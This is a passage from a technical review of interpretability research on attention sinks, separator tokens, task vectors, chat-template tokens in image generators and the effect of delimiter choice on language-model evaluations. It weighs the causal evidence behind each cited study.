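The evidence from a real model comes from Phi-3 Medium, where two tokens in a prompt acted as sinks in one layer 3 head. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by which sink they attended to. They found a similar grouping in the residual stream at layer 17 and take it as evidence that the model had used the tags.

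That conclusion goes too far, because no experiment removed the tags to see what changed. The grouping shows at most that the tags persist, and even that is uncertain. Tokens that attend to the same sink probably come from the same part of the text, so they could resemble one another in layer 17 because of their shared topic or position.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of compressing the model by 50%. OATS, which preserves a low-rank part of each weight matrix, kept sinks that the other two methods lost. With no examples in the prompt, all three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model outperformed the other two, one of which did not improve at all. This is weak evidence that the model needs tags to keep the examples apart, because compression changes weights throughout the model, including those of heads that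 copy patterns from the examples.

Beyond the averaging task, the NeurIPS version reports that probes can read information about a text's meaning from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. If a sink writes a different tag after a true statement than after a false one, its state must hold information about that statement. This would satisfy the first condition for a relay token, but a probe cannot show whether later layers use the information. The paper also reports that the mechanism involves more heads in reasoning models.

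### Whether a sink can also be a relay

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op account applies to the sink at the first token, while their own account applies to sinks at later tokens, which vary with the prompt. The first token cannot be a relay token because it has no earlier text to store. A later full stop or newline could be both a sink and a relay token.

A full stop with a massive activation can relay very little about the preceding sentence. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline has a massive activation, so later ones in the same text could relay more.

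In the Pythia attention heads that Tigges and colleagues examined, a comma received more attention than the words of its phrase. The comma has no sentiment of its own, but the value vectors at the comma carried the sentiment of the phrase. The high attention was therefore a useful clue to how the model worked, which patching then confirmed.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It trains a classifier to detect false answers from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, although it has no direct access to those vectors. Attention to such sinks is thus related to whether an answer is correct, but this could be true even if the sinks don't store facts from the text.

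### Keeping separators and discarding the text between them

If separators store enough information about the text before them, a model could discard that text and keep only the separators. *SepLLM* (2024) proposes doing this to save memory, by compressing each segment of text into the separator that follows it. In a document with one full stop every 20 tokens, keeping only the full stops would reduce the cache for distant text to a twentieth of its size.

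In the most informative test, the model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long document. *SepLLM* reports success in most cases, while StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method of keeping only the first and most recent tokens, cannot do the task because it has discarded the fact. StreamingLLM does keep the sinks, so keeping them is not enough for retrieval. If a model can still produce the fact after the words stating it have left the cache, some of the remaining states must contain it, and separators are the obvious candidates.

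Stored information is therefore the best explanation for this result, but how much a separator stores may depend on training. Training a model to reach distant text only through separators strongly favors storing information there, whereas an ordinary model can also attend to the original words. Running an unmodified model with the same reduced cache would show how much its separators already store. A comparison that keeps an equal number of evenly spaced tokens instead of separators would also help, since any token can collect information from the text before it. *SepLLM* adapts the method to Pythia, Llama-3-8B and Falcon-40B, so it is not limited to one family of models.

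### Adding sentence delimiters

Another approach keeps all the text and adds separators. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) placed an artificial marker after every sentence in the examples and questions given to a model, which then produced the marker in its answers. They used a dedicated segmentation model to find the sentence boundaries, whereas Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between content words. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models' parameters were left unchanged.

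| Test | Qwen2-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +5.5 | +4.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | +7.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.0 | −0.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | +12.5 | +6.8 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

The gains were largest for the two small models and for reading comprehension, which requires combining facts from several sentences. Relay tokens should help most here, because a marker after a sentence gives the model an extra position at which to collect the sentence's content.

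But the controls also support other explanations. Adding the same number of markers at random positions helped a little, so part of the gain comes from just having extra tokens. Markers at sentence boundaries helped more, and markers at fixed intervals worked best every 32 to 64 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence in these tests. Artificial markers improved results on all three tests in this comparison, whereas extra full stops and newlines did so inconsistently. If the benefit came only from having somewhere to store information, a full stop should work about as well as an artificial marker. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from a regular, unambiguous signal of structure.

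Llama3-8B fine-tuned on text with sentence markers scored higher on all seven benchmarks than the same model fine-tuned on ordinary text, including a gain from 56.7% to 62.8% on writing code. A third version, given ten "pause" tokens unrelated to sentence boundaries, did better than the version with sentence markers on GSM8k, MATH and DROP, but worse on MMLU and two harder tests of knowledge. For mathematics and reading, then, having extra positions for computation may matter more than where they are placed.

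Part of the benefit comes from training. Without markers in its input, the model fine-tuned with them scored 50.9% on DROP, compared with 54.3% when the markers were present and 48.5% for the model fine-tuned on ordinary text. On GSM8k, however, it scored 71.4% without them, slightly below the ordinary model's 72.5%.

Liu and colleagues found that the last token of each sentence attends more to the markers than to ordinary punctuation, and far more than to the average token. They interpret the markers as anchors that organise the flow of information. The attention scores fit this, but they would look the same if the markers were sinks that stored nothing. They acknowledge that causal analysis is still needed. Exchanging the markers' states between two prompts, as Chauhan and colleagues did with full stops, would test whether the markers relay the content of the sentences before them.

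## Chat-template, delimiter and answer-prompt tokens

The colon that ends the shed prompt receives attention only from itself, yet the model takes its answer from that position. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this step as a linear projection of the last token's hidden state, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$P(u \mid p) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,h(p)\big)_u$$

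Here $p$ is the prompt, $u$ is a candidate next token, $h(p)$ is the final hidden state at the last prompt token, and $W$ is a learned matrix.

The last prompt token is often a formatting token, such as a colon, an arrow or the newline after the assistant's role marker in a chat template. Zeroing this token's final state would show only that the model takes its answer from that state, as with the question mark in GPT-2. Examining what the state holds at intermediate layers is more informative.

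### Task vectors at the arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They tested whether the final arrow comes to hold the rule that the examples illustrate:

1. Give the model the examples followed by a different query, such as "Plum →", and save the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$.
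2. Give the model only "Corn →", without examples, and replace the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the saved one.
3. Run the remaining layers and see whether the model answers "Yellow".

The saved state is called a task vector. It cannot contain the answer for "Corn", because that query was not in the prompt used to compute the vector. If the model still answers correctly, the vector must hold something like the rule "name the colour", which later layers apply to "Corn".

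Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The best layer was an intermediate one, at a similar depth in all three LLaMA models.

The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. When the examples showed how to return the last item of a list, the model did so 95% of the time. After Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for returning the first item, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. This matches the earlier patching experiments, where the answer also followed the inserted information.

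These experiments provide little evidence about arrows themselves. The researchers overwrite the state of the token in step 2, so that token could be anything. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) takes the vector from the last equals sign because its prompts use equals signs in place of the others' arrows. The symbol may still help a model recognise the format, but the vector's location depends on where the query ends.

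Earlier arrows matter less than the last one. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that inserting vectors at several arrows gives modest but consistent gains over inserting one at the last arrow. It attributes the last arrow's dominance to its being the only arrow that can gather information from the entire prompt. The last arrow also affects the output more directly, since an earlier arrow can affect the answer only if a later position attends to it.

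A task vector does not always form. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts one as formed only if the model performs nearly as well with the vector inserted as with the examples, and better than with neither. Hendel and colleagues tested tasks with one-token answers, so their results don't show that one state at the end of a prompt could hold everything needed for a long answer. They also did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

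### Template tokens in image generators

Image generation is the hardest case for any simple rule about formatting tokens. A text-to-image diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over several steps. In the models discussed here, text and image tokens form one sequence and can attend to each other.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image gets its text tokens from a language model that reads the user's request inside a chat template. Five template tokens follow the request: the marker that closes the user's turn, a newline, the marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another newline. In a chat, the language model would begin its reply after the last newline.

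On 553 short prompts from GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, the five template tokens received 19% of the attention from image tokens. The prompt's roughly eight content tokens received 4.6% in total. Most of the remaining attention went to other image tokens. When prompts averaged 82 content tokens, the content tokens received more attention in total than the template tokens, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each content token.

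To test whether these five tokens carry prompt information into the image model, Li and colleagues averaged the tokens' states over 100 prompts and substituted that average for the real states in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the original and altered images was 0.99, and the mean was 0.93. A few images changed drastically, some into a generic portrait of a person, which the model also produces for an empty prompt. Stronger guidance toward the prompt repaired most of these failures.

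The average differed from the real states by about a third of their length, so the states did vary with the prompt, but in most cases the image model made little use of that variation. On this evidence, we might classify the template tokens as sinks that carry almost nothing.

But the test changed the states only at the input to the image model, and later layers could still write new information to them. Li and colleagues therefore intervened inside the network, using a single denoising step and comparing a run for "An apple" with one for "A banana". The table shows how the intervention affected the apple.

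| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop template tokens from attending to the prompt's content tokens | Apple largely intact |
| Stop template tokens from attending to image tokens | Apple disappears once the block covers the first two layers |
| Copy the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run | Image changes drastically after a fraction of the layers, but no banana appears |
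| Copy the content tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run | Apple almost unchanged until nearly all layers are altered, and no banana appears |

Li and colleagues infer from the blocking experiments that information about the object takes an indirect route. It passes from the prompt to the image tokens in the first layer, from the image tokens to the template tokens in the second, and back to the image tokens in later layers. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the image tokens in the first layer alone has little effect, which fits this route because the image tokens are still pure noise at that point.

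The averaged states could be harmless because a template token can start with almost no information about the prompt and acquire it two layers later through this route.

It is less certain that the template tokens hold the object's identity. If they did, and the image tokens relied on them for it, copying their states from the banana run should have produced a banana. Instead, the image moved toward the model's default. The image tokens still held information about the apple, which may have conflicted with what the template tokens supplied. Li and colleagues accept that the content tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the identity. Some of the damage from blocking attention may also come from the unusual states that any masking can create.

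They also present an experiment on attention heads as evidence that the template tokens store the object. They copied queries, keys and values from the banana run one head at a time, ordering the heads by their attention to the prompt's content. Starting with the heads that attended to it most did not produce a banana, while starting with those that attended to it least produced one after about 18% of the 1,440 heads. This shows that largely different heads read the prompt and determine the object. It does not show that the template tokens store the object, because the copied vectors included those of the image tokens.

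Attention to the template tokens is near zero in the first layer and peaks around layer 20 of 60. But copying only the early-layer heads from this group turned the apple into a banana, while copying only the middle-layer heads left it almost unchanged. Li and colleagues interpret the middle layers as carrying the object's identity forward without changing it.

Removing heads gives another comparison. Li and colleagues removed 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured accuracy on GenEval.

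| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Those attending most to the prompt's content | 75.5% |
| Those attending most to template tokens | 69.6% |
| Random selection | 51.3% |

They emphasise that heads attending to template tokens matter more than heads attending to the prompt. But both groups matter much less than a random selection of heads, which probably includes many of those that assemble the image. Heads that attended heavily to template tokens were therefore less important than average, at least after the early steps had determined what the object would be.

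Attention also concentrates on particular tokens in two other image models, but the tokens differ. In Krea-2-Turbo, the newline after "assistant" most often receives the most attention of any text token. In FLUX.2, whose template includes a fixed instruction in English, the word "that" most often does. Evidently a token can attract this attention because it is the same in every prompt, even if it is an ordinary word.

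This route cannot occur in the same form in a decoder language model, because a decoder's template tokens cannot attend to the reply that follows them, whereas Qwen-Image's template tokens can attend to later image tokens. A decoder's template tokens can still collect information directly from the request or from earlier turns of a conversation. Part of the method does transfer to decoders, but averaging a template token's state at one layer tests only what the model depends on from that token at that layer. Ruling out storage at later layers would require repeating the test at several depths.

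### Attention from a formatting token

An attention map has a row for each position that gives attention and a column for each position that receives it, so attention sinks show up as columns. The row for a formatting token shows which positions the model attends to when processing that token, and these can differ greatly from the positions it attends to elsewhere.

In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) used such rows to decide which attention heads should keep more of the prompt in memory. They scored each head by the largest weight it gave to any single prompt position, leaving out the sink at the start and the most recent tokens. They built a reference ranking of heads from these scores, accumulated over the whole generated answer, and checked how well a ranking from a single position predicted it.

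| Position used to rank heads | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token, average | 0.58 |
| First generated token, average | 0.77 |
| First generated token, HumanEval | 0.41 |
| First content token, HumanEval | 0.77 |

Answers to HumanEval, a programming test, begin with about five formatting tokens on average, such as newlines and the marks that open a code block. The 0.41 figure is for the first generated token, not an average over all formatting tokens. A likely reason for the low value is that opening a code block requires little information from the prompt, while copying a function's name requires attending to it.

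Go and Park define formatting broadly, including articles and programming keywords such as "def". Their ranking measures how sharply heads attend, not the effect of removing them. The practical test is whether a model still answers well after the method discards most of its memory of the prompt.

On RULER, a test of long-text retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.1% with 3% of the memory when the method took its measurements at the first content token, and 61.0% when it took them at the first generated token. Measuring at the first content token may have improved the choice of which tokens to keep, which the method makes using the same position. A better ranking of heads probably does not explain most of the gap, because both positions predicted the reference ranking about equally well on RULER.

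To choose tokens, Go and Park calculate how much a head's output would change if a token left the cache and the other weights grew to fill the gap:

$$\Delta o_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Here $o$ is the head's output before the removal, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the token's weight and value vector, as before. In the earlier example with "Paris", the newline's contribution was only 0.7%. But removing it would change the output by a vector of length 2.36, compared with 0.19 for "Paris" and 0.08 for "capital". The formula ranks sinks highly, so the method keeps them without a special rule.

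Go and Park had to exclude attention sinks when ranking heads. Mistral-7B has a second sink just before the first newline of the prompt. In 12 of RULER's 13 tasks, it receives 5.5% to 8.9% of the attention, while no position in the corresponding part of the prompt exceeds 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Because the sink's position depends on the fixed instruction that opens each task, including it could let the instruction's layout determine which heads appeared important.

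### Delimiters between examples

A formatting token can also affect an answer by changing how the model processes the content around it. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU for 30 delimiters.

| Model | Newline | Average of 30 | Best | Worst |
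|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 39.8 | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (&) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 49.7 | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0 | 43.4 | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1 | 73.7 | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 69.3 | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) |

(The paper's summary gives 41.5 as Qwen's lowest score, but the full results include a lower one.)

Newlines worked better than average in all four open models, but slightly worse than average in GPT-4o. The exclamation mark was best for three of the open models and third from last for GPT-4o. How well a delimiter works therefore depends on the model. The GPT-4o results are harder to compare with the others, because Su and colleagues had to extract its answers from generated text but could use the open models' probabilities.

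The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-challenge, a set of science questions, the best and worst delimiters differed by only 1.8 points for Qwen and 2.6 for the larger Llama. On commonsense questions, the larger Llama's accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 74.9% depending on the delimiter.

Part of the difficulty seems to be recognising the delimiter as a delimiter. When the prompt named the character that separated the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The added line contained no facts about the questions, so the model evidently had trouble using the prompt's structure.

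Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with varied delimiters does not make a model more robust. However, their control, Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on ordinary data, already scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 delimiters, which left little room to improve robustness. They give no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it may have been robust already, or ordinary fine-tuning may have made it so. Either way, the large swings in the table are not inevitable in language models.

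To investigate why delimiters affect accuracy, Su and colleagues used a task in which the model looks up a key in a list of examples and returns the matching value. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They report that newlines raised the "attention score" of the correct key by 25% compared with spaces, and conclude that a good delimiter steers attention toward the relevant content.

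The score comes from feature ablation, which removes or replaces part of the input and records how the output changes. It therefore measures influence on the output, not attention weights. By this measure, the correct key had more influence when newlines separated the examples. Better-directed attention could cause this, but so could any other change that helps the model find the right entry. Many tokenizers attach a space to the following word, so replacing newlines with spaces may also change the content tokens.

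A direct test would be to copy the attention weights from a run with newlines into a run with another delimiter, provided the tokens line up. If accuracy rose, the newlines' effect on attention would be a cause of the better answers. Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with two checkpoints of one model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a mechanism that could help a model keep track of such boundaries. They split the weights of a four-layer language model into small parts and tested which parts mattered on each input. In the second layer, one part of the key matrices responds to brackets, punctuation and newlines, as well as common words such as "the" and "and". Together with a part of the query matrices that is active at every position, it draws attention to earlier full stops, commas and newlines. Some heads attend to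 tokens a few positions back and others to tokens much further back.

In this case, the useful information may be the identity of the formatting token itself. Continuing the text correctly can depend on whether a bracket is still open, or whether the last list item began with a dash. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested these uses but did not trace how later layers use what the heads copy. One test would be to replace the value vector of an opening bracket with that of a comma, hold the attention weights fixed, and check whether the model still closes the bracket.
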